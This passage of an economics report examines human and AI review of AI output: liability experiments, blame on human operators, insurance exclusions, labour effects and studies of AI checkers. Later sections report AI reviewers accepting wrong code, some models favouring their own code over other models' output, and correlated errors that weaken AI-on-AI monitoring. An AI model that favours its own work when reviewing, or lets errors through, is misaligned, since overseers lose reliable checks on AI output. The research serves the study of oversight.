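| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. In both the second and third columns, the doctor gave a non-standard dose. American adults and German physicians thought this clearly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but its recommendation made almost no difference to German adults. The American results matched those of an earlier experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Attitudes to AI may have changed since Tacconelli and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and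 2024.

If real courts behave like these participants, the safest course for a doctor is often to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the radiology experiments, says doctors have an incentive not to disagree because courts will hold it against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then face unnecessary scans and worry, and everyone pays for the extra care. Liability may therefore discourage the independent judgment that an employer wants from a reviewer.

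These experiments show what sways people better than they predict verdicts. Participants read a short story online and answered individually, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and have to agree with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury. The doctor is the only defendant in the stories, so they don't show how jurors would divide damages between a doctor, a hospital and a developer. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer case, and their German physicians came from academic hospitals, so they may not have had the forensic experience of court-appointed experts.

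### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works with an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility for its failures, even with little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though here the person protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument they relied on gave them the wrong impression. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made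 mistakes, but objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had disrupted the sensors, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. The official crash report focused on the pilots' actions. In 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter because it found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash.

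An appeals court reversed that decision in May 2026 and held the two companies solely responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). It fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor problems, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, so the convictions are not final. If they stand, the court will have moved the blame away from the pilots 17 years after the crash.

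Elish's theory fits the criminal side of the Uber case better. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the woman's family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

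The driver was partly to blame because she could have watched the road. But people are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, and Uber had given her that job. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver ended up with a criminal record. Uber settled the family's civil claim, so no court decided how to divide civil liability between Uber and the driver.

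In a case against Tesla, a jury divided responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). In August 2025 the jury put 33 per cent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee.

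Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. Because McGee was also at fault, Tesla avoided paying roughly $86 million of that. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owes far more than the full compensation.

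The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises a brief supporting Tesla. The brief argues that the punitive award has no legal basis and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court removed only the punitive award, the driver, as the human supervisor, would bear two-thirds of the loss.

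McGee's fault could reduce the damages Tesla owed because he was Tesla's customer, not its employee. If he had been making deliveries for a company at the time, that company would probably have been liable for his two-thirds share. A hospital or law firm that pays its own staff to approve AI output is in the same position as that company.

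## How liability rules and insurance change the amount of review

Whoever pays for an AI's errors has a reason to prevent them. An operator can do this by checking the output, and a developer by making the AI more accurate. Existing law can put the loss on either or both, so changing the law could alter how much review operators buy. An operator insured against the loss also has less to gain from review.

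### Whether the operator or the developer should pay

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who chooses between a safe course and a risky one, such as a surgeon deciding whether to operate. Operating earns her V, but for a share q of patients it causes harm H, and she also suffers a loss d from distress and damage to her reputation.

The surgeon can buy advice from an AI. The advice is reliable with probability ρ, and reliable advice is always right. Otherwise the AI has hallucinated, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. She can check the advice at a cost k, which exposes a hallucination with probability m.

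The paper's numerical illustration sets V at 4, H at 20, d at 4, q at 0.3, k at 0.2 and m at 0.8. Without the AI, the surgeon would not operate, because the expected harm of 0.3 × 24, or 7.2, exceeds the 4 she would earn. She considers operating only when the AI recommends it.

If the AI is 80 per cent reliable, about 4.5 per cent of its recommendations to operate are wrong. When the surgeon is liable for the harm, following a recommendation unchecked is worth about 2.9 to her. Checking it first is worth 3.1, even though the check costs 0.2 and leads her to turn away some suitable patients, so she checks. She bears every cost in the model, so her choice is also best for society. On these figures, she checks when the AI's reliability is between 14 and 89 per cent. Below that range she doesn't operate, and above it she follows the advice unchecked.

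If the developer is liable whenever the surgeon follows its AI's advice, she risks only her reputation. Following the recommendation is now worth 3.8 to her if she doesn't check it and 3.3 if she does. On these figures, she never checks, however unreliable the AI is.

Developer liability has a different advantage in that it gives the developer a reason to make its system more accurate, since each improvement reduces the damages it expects to pay. If the surgeon bears the liability, the developer spends nothing on extra accuracy because it can't charge her more for it. She knows the general standard of AI systems, but she can't see how much a developer has spent on improving its own.

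The better rule therefore depends on how reliable the AI already is. With the paper's figures, operator liability produces the larger total gain until the AI's baseline reliability reaches about 65 per cent, and developer liability does so above that. Between that point and 89 per cent, developer liability is better overall even though it ends review that would still be worthwhile.

At a baseline of 70 per cent, operator liability leads to harm for 0.9 per cent of patients and a successful operation for 51 per cent, compared with 2.9 and 63 per cent under developer liability. Developer liability counts as better in the model on the assumption that the developer fully compensates injured patients. That assumption is doubtful when the harm is death or permanent injury.

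### How better technology can stop useful checking

A surgeon who cares more about her reputation does some checking even when the developer is liable, but she stops too soon. If d is 20 instead of 4 and the other figures stay the same, checking is worthwhile until the AI is 96 per cent reliable, but a surgeon who doesn't pay for the harm stops at 83 per cent.

An AI that improves from just below 83 per cent to just above it therefore loses its reviewer. She had been catching 80 per cent of hallucinations, so the rate of harm would rise about fivefold if nothing else changed. The developer would invest more in accuracy because nobody would be catching the AI's errors. But if accuracy is expensive to improve, the total gain from using the AI can fall. De Chiara and colleagues also find that when reviewers become better at spotting hallucinations, the developer expects to pay less in damages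 and may choose a less accurate AI than would be best.

### Making the developer pay only if the operator checked

A conditional rule is meant to give both parties a reason to take care. The developer pays for an error if the surgeon checked the advice, and the surgeon pays if she didn't. This can lead to useful checks while keeping some pressure on the developer, but it also rewards checks that do little good.

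With the paper's original figures, the surgeon would go on checking until the AI was about 93 per cent reliable, instead of 89, if a court could find out what her check revealed. If the court could establish only that she had checked, she would continue until about 95 per cent. In that case she would also operate after discovering a hallucination, because the developer would still have to pay, so her check would protect her without helping the patient.

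The incentive is even stranger for low-risk work, where the expert would go ahead without any AI advice. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of harm costing $100,000, and a court can see what the check found. An expert who checks and finds nothing wrong passes the liability to the developer. Before the cost of the check, this is worth

(1 − m) × 0.01 × $100,000

to her. That comes to $200 if she detects 80 per cent of hallucinations and $800 if she detects 20 per cent. The worse she is at checking, the more she gains from doing it, because she is less likely to find a problem that would leave her liable.

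The conditional rule also gives the developer no reason to improve the AI further once it is so reliable that operators no longer check its work, because the operator is then liable. A court could instead split the damages, but making the operator liable for a larger share encourages checking while weakening the developer's incentive to improve accuracy, and a smaller share does the opposite.

The case for developer liability depends on operators being unable to see how accurate an AI is. If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and operator liability alone would encourage the right amount of checking and investment. Independent tests and published error rates would therefore strengthen the case for holding operators liable. The model is theoretical, with one developer and no data on real experts. It also assumes that the person who checks the advice pays for the harm and can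 afford to.

### Reviewers who cannot afford the damages

Many reviewers could not pay in full for the harm they were liable for. In a 2005 paper that De Chiara and colleagues treat as a key predecessor, Hay and Spier studied who should be liable when people harm others while using a product. If users can pay in full and can see how much manufacturers have invested in safety, it is best to make the users solely liable. If users can't pay in full, it may be better to make the manufacturer liable for the shortfall.

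Suppose a self-employed reviewer has $20,000 and no insurance. One AI draft in 10,000 contains an error that would cause a loss of $344,000. Careful attention costs her $2 a draft and catches 60 per cent of errors, so it prevents about $21 of expected harm a draft. But she can't lose more than $20,000, so it reduces her own expected loss by only $1.20 a draft, and she has no financial reason to make the effort.

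The reviewer would need to have about $33,000 at risk for staying attentive to be worth it to her. If the AI made ten times as many errors, $3,300 would be enough. So the fewer errors the AI makes, the wealthier the reviewer must be for the threat of damages to keep her attentive. Making the developer liable for the other $324,000 would give it a reason to improve the AI, but would not increase the amount the reviewer stands to lose.

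When the reviewer is an employee, her employer usually has to pay for her negligence. This makes the patient more likely to receive the money, but the threat of damages gives the reviewer little reason to check. Her employer has to motivate her through pay, seeded checks or the risk of dismissal. Whether or not the reviewer is an employee, her signature can cover a loss only up to what she, her employer or an insurer can pay.

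### How contracts and insurance divide the loss

Software contracts commonly cap what the vendor will pay, often at the previous year's fees. Insurance policies also have a limit, and a deductible that the customer pays first. Suppose a hospital owes a patient $344,000. Its contract with the developer caps the developer's share at $60,000, and its insurance has a $25,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. The table shows how the hospital, developer and insurer would divide the loss, with and without a policy clause that excludes AI.

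| Who pays | Policy covers AI errors | Policy excludes AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insurer | $250,000 | $0 |
| Hospital | $34,000 | $284,000 |

The exclusion multiplies the hospital's own loss by about eight, which gives it a much stronger reason to prevent errors, either by reviewing more or by using less AI. A small clinic that couldn't pay $284,000 might go bankrupt and leave the patient without most of her compensation.

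Vendor terms can also affect review directly. De Chiara and colleagues note that some AI developers disclaim responsibility and urge users to verify the AI's output. Armilla's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* describes an Anthropic policy that required a qualified professional to review AI content before use in fields such as law and finance. An operator that broke such a term would give the developer an argument against paying. By contrast, Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output.

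Insurers could reward review with lower premiums if they could observe it. In the earlier example, an average error costs $5,000, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors for $32 a draft, including the cost of false alarms. Suppose the insurer covers the whole loss and charges 40 per cent more than it expects to pay out.

| AI's error rate | Review | Premium per draft | Cost of review | Total |
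|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | $140 | $0 | $140 |
| 2% | Every draft | $56 | $32 | $88 |
| 0.5% | None | $35 | $0 | $35 |
| 0.5% | Every draft | $14 | $32 | $46 |

Insurance makes review slightly more attractive here, because each dollar of expected loss avoided saves $1.40 in premiums. An insured operator finds review worth paying for when the AI's error rate is above about 0.76 per cent, compared with 1.07 per cent for an operator without insurance. But the operator with the better AI would still choose insurance without a reviewer.

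The result changes if the insurer can't tell whether anyone is reviewing. The premium is then the same with or without review, and the operator saves only the deductible when a reviewer catches an error. With a deductible of $500 and an error rate of 2 per cent, review would save the operator $6 a draft and cost $32. The operator would drop the reviewer, and the insurer would have to raise its premiums to cover the extra claims.

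### AI exclusions in force in 2026

Until recently most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard general liability forms that many insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional AI exclusions, which Verisk described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

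| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state records found 2,369 exclusion filings in force across 49 states by mid-year. These are regulatory filings, not policies as the article's title suggests. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't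 know how many insurers were adopting them.

These forms make no exception for output that a person has reviewed. CG 35 08, published as Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. If a manufacturer used AI to draft the safety instructions for a heater and an engineer approved them, an injury caused by a mistake in the instructions could still fall under the exclusion. The manufacturer might argue that the engineer's negligence caused the injury. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach, and no leading court decision had settled the question when Insurance Journal reported on it.

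Doctors, lawyers and accountants usually insure against professional mistakes under separate policies, which the ISO forms don't change. Some insurers have written AI exclusions for those too. Berkley has one for errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and for policies that protect directors and people who manage others' money. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI. An accountant with such a policy could make a claim less likely by checking every figure in an AI draft, but he would still have no cover for an error he missed.

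One reason for the exclusions is that AI can repeat the same mistake many times. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Insurers have little loss history from which to price that risk.

A reviewer could help but might not need to approve every item. If she has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a defect each time she sees it, and each chance is independent, she has a 99 per cent chance of noticing it at least once in five defective units. The chances may well not be independent, because a defect that is hard to see in one unit is hard to see in the next. Even so, an insurer worried mainly about repeated errors has more reason to ask for frequent sampling than for approval of every output, and sampling takes fewer hours.

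### What AI insurance covers and whether it rewards review

Some insurers cover AI risks that others exclude. Testudo, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's of London insurance market, designed a policy for companies that use other firms' generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, written before its launch, the policy would cover financial loss from negligent AI errors, bodily injury, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and accidental disclosure of data. It would not cover AI developers. Armilla, another start-up, offers cover with Lloyd's for AI that performs worse than promised, and the reinsurer Munich Re also sells AI insurance.

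The market for AI-specific insurance was still small in late 2026. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says most companies haven't bought a policy specifically for AI (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that no "admitted" product (one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state) replaced the excluded cover. In Britain, some insurers have begun to state in ordinary business policies that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

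Insurers ask about human review. The large insurance broker WTW reports in *Insuring the AI age* (2025) that underwriters generally favour a human in the loop for critical decisions. Some will insure fully autonomous AI, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe questionnaires for professional firms that cover their human-in-the-loop procedures, and Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that insurers look for someone able to override the model. The British broker Get Indemnity tells customers on its page *AI Liability Insurance* that insurers expect an employee to validate the data that goes into an AI, which is a different job from checking its output.

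There is no public evidence that any insurer gives a set discount for human review, or of how much less an operator with human review pays for cover. Francis-Pike and colleagues say only that prices may come to depend on how well firms govern their AI. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion. Lower limits on cover for autonomous systems do penalise operators for having no reviewer, but without figures we cannot tell whether the penalty is large enough to cover a reviewer's salary.

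Insurers may also favour human reviewers regardless of how many errors they catch. The broker WTW explains that when a human is in the loop, a failure looks like human error, which traditional insurance readily covers. WTW acknowledges that scholars call such a person a "liability sponge", an idea similar to Elish's moral crumple zone. The new exclusions weaken this advantage because they can apply even when a person approved the output.

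A questionnaire can show that an operator has a review procedure, but not that its reviewers are attentive. Testudo planned to avoid invasive audits, and National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reports that Testudo can price a company's AI risk from an external review. That would make cover easier to buy, but an outsider would struggle to see whether employees read what they approve. An insurer that wanted to reward effective review could ask what share of deliberately planted errors a company's reviewers catch, and base the premium on the answer.

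### Buying an insured outcome instead of a review

Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell an "indemnified outcome", which is a finished piece of work with a promise to pay the customer if it turns out to be wrong. The seller might charge for each use of the AI, plus a premium that is higher for tasks that are harder to verify. To make a profit, it would need enough data on past failures to estimate claims and enough capital to pay them.

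Traditional insurers have the capital to cover losses but can't see how an AI system behaves from day to day, as the companies that run it can. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect these companies either to insure their own products or to partner with insurers. They cite ElevenLabs, which launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026. Outside insurers agreed to cover the agent after the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certified it, using simulated attacks to estimate its risks.

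They forecast that people will remain important, because a seller can safely insure only work that it can verify. They expect the best experts to gather in a few firms that underwrite AI output, where the experts will check samples because they can't check everything. They also warn that using one AI to verify another can create false confidence if both have the same blind spots.

An insurer needs a good estimate of how often errors occur and what they cost, which it can get by testing the system and sampling its work rather than checking every output. In the premium example, the operator of the better AI pays $35 a draft for cover alone and $46 for cover with a reviewer. Once the insurer is confident that the error rate is 0.5 per cent, the operator has no financial reason to keep the reviewer. Digital Diagnostics' promise to reimburse clinics already works roughly this way, since no physician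 reads the image. Insuring outcomes could therefore replace most of the people who review individual outputs with a smaller number who test systems for many customers at once.

De Chiara's model suggests that when a developer accepts liability by contract, promising to pay for its AI's errors, it has a reason to improve the AI, while its customers have less reason to check the AI's work. De Chiara and colleagues make only the point about the developer's incentive when they discuss Microsoft's copyright promise. They say the promise could encourage customers to adopt the AI and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement.

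Such a promise is worth only as much as the seller can pay. If a fault in one widely used model caused thousands of losses in the same week, a start-up could run out of money just as a reviewer with $20,000 would. Customers might reasonably keep some people who could detect such a fault early, or insist that a well-capitalised insurer back the promise. Insurance also can't restore a patient's health or a law firm's reputation, so some operators would pay for review even when cover alone was cheaper. Where the law requires a person to approve the output, an operator that buys an insured outcome still has to pay the reviewer.

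## How review changes hours of work and labour's share of cost

An operator that pays for human review may still need far fewer people than before, because checking work usually takes less time than producing it. Recall Gan's formula for the human labour behind each unit of output:

H = e × s + (1 − e) × r

where e is the share of producing tasks, s the human labour that each still takes, and r the retained review share.

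A better AI reduces s, which cuts total labour more in jobs where producing takes a larger share of the labour. Gan's example sets s at 1 and r at 0.5. In a job with e = 0.6, producing takes 0.6 of the 0.8 units of labour, or 75 per cent, so a 10 per cent fall in s cuts total labour by 7.5 per cent. In a job with e = 0.4, producing takes 0.4 of the 0.7 units, so the same fall cuts total labour by 5.7 per cent.

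The retained share, r, has a larger effect on labour as automation proceeds. In the first job, a 10 per cent fall in r cuts labour by 2.5 per cent while people still produce everything. Once AI has taken over nine-tenths of the producing, checking makes up 0.2 of the remaining 0.26 units of labour, and the same fall in r cuts labour by 7.7 per cent. In a job that is already mostly review, quicker review can therefore reduce labour much more than better drafting can.

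### Why hours can fall while labour's share stays high

Suppose a professional takes 60 minutes to do a task. AI then does the task instead, at a cost equal to 3 minutes of her pay, and she reviews the result in 15 minutes. Review takes 25 per cent of the original time, close to the 27 per cent that Patwardhan and colleagues found for professional tasks. Her hours per task fall by 75 per cent, but her pay still makes up 15/18 of the cost, or 83 per cent, so someone who looked only at labour's share would think that little had changed.

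If the AI's price then fell by 90 per cent, labour's share of the cost would rise to 98 per cent, even though her review would take no longer. If her review were cut to 3 minutes instead, labour's share would fall to 50 per cent.

Total hours also depend on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. Output would have to quadruple to keep hours unchanged. If the provider passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 70 per cent. Economists measure the response to a price change with the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, hours stay the same when

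(60/18)^ε = 60/15

which gives an elasticity of about 1.15. The table shows what happens at other values.

| Elasticity of demand | Output | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | Down 54% |
| 1 | 3.3 times as much | Down 17% |
| 1.15 | 4 times as much | No change |
| 1.5 | 6.1 times as much | Up 52% |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, so hours fall in proportion to labour's share of cost. If the provider passes on only half the saving, the elasticity has to be about 3.2 to keep hours unchanged.

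Demand for some services will not respond that strongly. A company needs one set of annual accounts however cheap they become. Demand for software may respond more. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted an AI coding agent. The amount of code added rose by 281 per cent in the first month, but the gain faded after two months. The increase also doesn't show that demand rose, because nobody had to buy the extra code.

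### How much work partial automation leaves

The 60-minute example assumes that AI does the whole task and a person checks it. Firms can also automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. Li and colleagues studied this choice for 420 tasks in 263 occupations, all of which involve interpreting visual information. They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work had to be, then estimated which level of AI accuracy would cost a firm least. Where automation was worthwhile for a single firm, most of the labour saving came from partial automation.

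In their model, the time a person needs depends on how much uncertainty the AI leaves. As a simplified example, a yes-or-no question with even odds contains one bit of uncertainty. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time leaves 0.47 bits, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves 0.08. If human time were proportional to the remaining uncertainty, the first AI would save 53 per cent of that time and the second 92 per cent.

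Real reviewers, like the Northwestern radiologists, may save much less, because they often don't know where the uncertainty is.

Li and colleagues describe partial automation as a lasting arrangement, but it may not leave people many hours of work. They estimate that when a system is shared by every firm with the same task, the firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of that task. People keep more of the work when a task is complex and has many parts.

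### When output grows faster than checking capacity

If AI makes drafts cheap, an operator may produce more of them than its reviewers can read. Gan gives the share that it can check as

a + (1 − a) × (human capacity ÷ human checking load)

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Here a is the share of checking that a machine can do reliably, such as running a test, and the load is the time that people would need to check everything that comes in.

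Suppose the mechanical share, a, is 20 per cent and the operator has half the human capacity it needs to check the rest. It can then check 60 per cent of its output (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If output doubles and the operator hires nobody, the checked share falls to 40 per cent, and the number of unchecked drafts rises from 40 out of 100 to 120 out of 200. To restore the 60 per cent share, the operator could double its reviewers' hours or raise the mechanical share to about 47 per cent. Growing output therefore raises the demand for reviewers only if somebody insists on keeping the checked share up.

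The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, did insist on human review. Gan reports that the number of papers under review rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, while the number of reviews rose 16-fold to 75,859. Each paper has received about four reviews since 2021. ICLR kept up partly by requiring, from 2025, that every submission have an author registered to review. Human review grew with output, but people did it largely as a duty rather than as paid work.

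Reviewers showed some signs of being stretched. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly by 2023. Gan doesn't treat these changes as proof of an AI effect, because the conference's rules changed over the same period.

Each check can also take longer. Shen and colleagues cite telemetry from more than 10,000 software developers, in which review time per proposed change rose by 91 per cent in teams that used AI heavily.

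### Whether verification becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues build a theory of the whole economy on this bottleneck. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work, whereas the cost of verifying it depends on human time. In their model, a check costs

wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience

The waiting time matters because the expert answers for the outcome as well as reading the draft. Experienced people verify more efficiently, but their wages may rise faster than their efficiency. If an expert with twice the experience of another works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 1.5 times as much.

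Employers pay for a check only if it costs less than their verification budget, which rises with their liability. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire experts in fields such as healthcare and finance. They expect much less checking of work such as corporate strategy, where mistakes take years to appear and it is unclear who pays for them. The "runaway risk zone" is their term for work that AI can do cheaply but that people can't afford to check, and they expect competition to push firms into it.

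So verification can become scarce without employing many people. Scarcity would raise a good reviewer's hourly pay, but employers could respond by checking only a sample of the work, or none of it. If they can't skip the check, labour's share of cost rises as AI gets cheaper, as in the case where it rose to 98 per cent.

Catalini and colleagues contrast their theory with a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually takes over every task that growth depends on. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before, but labour's share of national income approaches zero because computing grows without limit. The two theories differ mainly over whether AI can also take over verification.

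### Whether AI checkers will shrink human review

An AI checker can displace a human reviewer without being as good as she is. In the earlier example with $5,000 errors, human review costs more than it saves when the error rate is below about 1.07 per cent. Suppose the AI errs in 2 per cent of its drafts, and a second AI catches half of these errors for a few cents a draft. The error rate falls to 1 per cent, and the operator no longer has a financial reason to pay the reviewer.

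AI review is already cheap enough for this. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The most accurate setting cost 12 cents a review, caught 55 per cent of the wrong changes and rejected 6 per cent of the correct ones. Human programmers in the experiments described earlier caught 39 and 49 per cent of errors, but they were reviewing different code.

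Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that runs such reviews. But the detection rate they report may be too low rather than too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour the stricter test checked.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that AI reviewers were much weaker. They gave ten models code that AI agents had submitted as finished. For each wrong piece, they included a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven models accepted at least 77 per cent of the wrong code, and the other three rejected at least 41 per cent of the correct code.

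Those three stricter models, all from OpenAI, rejected other models' code more often than their own, whether or not it was correct. Each accepted between 68 and 82 per cent of its own wrong code, but only 37 to 52 per cent of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 45 to 61 per cent of other models' correct code, compared with 14 to 34 per cent of their own. They were not much better at judging other models' code than their own, so the case for using a different model as the checker is weaker than the figures for wrong code alone suggest.

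### Whether AI checkers make the same mistakes

If two checkers miss shares a and b of the errors, the share that both miss is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of models that judge the same claims. Across 15 openly available models, they found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between families, when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity.

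If two AI checkers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 16 per cent of errors would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, for two models from the same family, the share would be about 25 per cent. Replacing the second checker with an equally accurate model from another family would lower the correlation to 0.26 and the share to about 22 per cent. Replacing it instead with a model from the same family that catches 70 per cent of errors would lower the share further, to about 20 per cent.

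In Gorbett and colleagues' own data, pairing models from different families made almost no difference to how often both were wrong. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent. With another method of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, and errors may coincide more when one model checks another's work.

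Adding checkers soon helps very little. A standard formula treats n checkers with an average correlation of ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten checkers are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of checkers is worth more than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten AI judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two.

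*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote does not show which one. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated.

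A second model can still be a useful reviewer if it is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5, repairing 26 that had failed and breaking 5 that had worked. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 and broke 13.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its difference from the original model.

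Human reviewers' errors are not fully independent of the AI's either, since Chanda's physicians, working alone, were wrong more often than usual on the questions that the AI got wrong. For employment, the important figure is the share of an AI checker's missed errors that a person would catch, and none of these experiments measured it. If people mostly miss the same errors as the AI checker, the case for paying them is weaker than their overall detection rate suggests.

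People may also be able to check work without reading it. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. When the agents learned from an outside check only that a request had failed, and were allowed one repair, the share of chains they completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent. A person can often give agents that information by trying out the finished program. The operator would still need someone to do this, but for less time than it takes to read the code.

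### Employment in production-heavy jobs since 2012

Gan also compared the model with US employment data. A language model scored 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, on how much each task involves producing work and how much it involves judging work. On a random sample of 200 tasks, its scores correlated at 0.81 with the average scores of four people.

White-collar occupations that involved more producing grew more slowly in every period Gan examined from 2012 onwards. Occupations with a score for producing one standard deviation higher grew about 1.35 percentage points a year more slowly in 2016–2019, 0.69 in 2019–2022 and 1.05 in 2022–2025. The pattern began long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Gan detected no break afterwards. However, the test could reliably detect only a change nearly as large as the effect itself, so it could have missed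 a moderate one.

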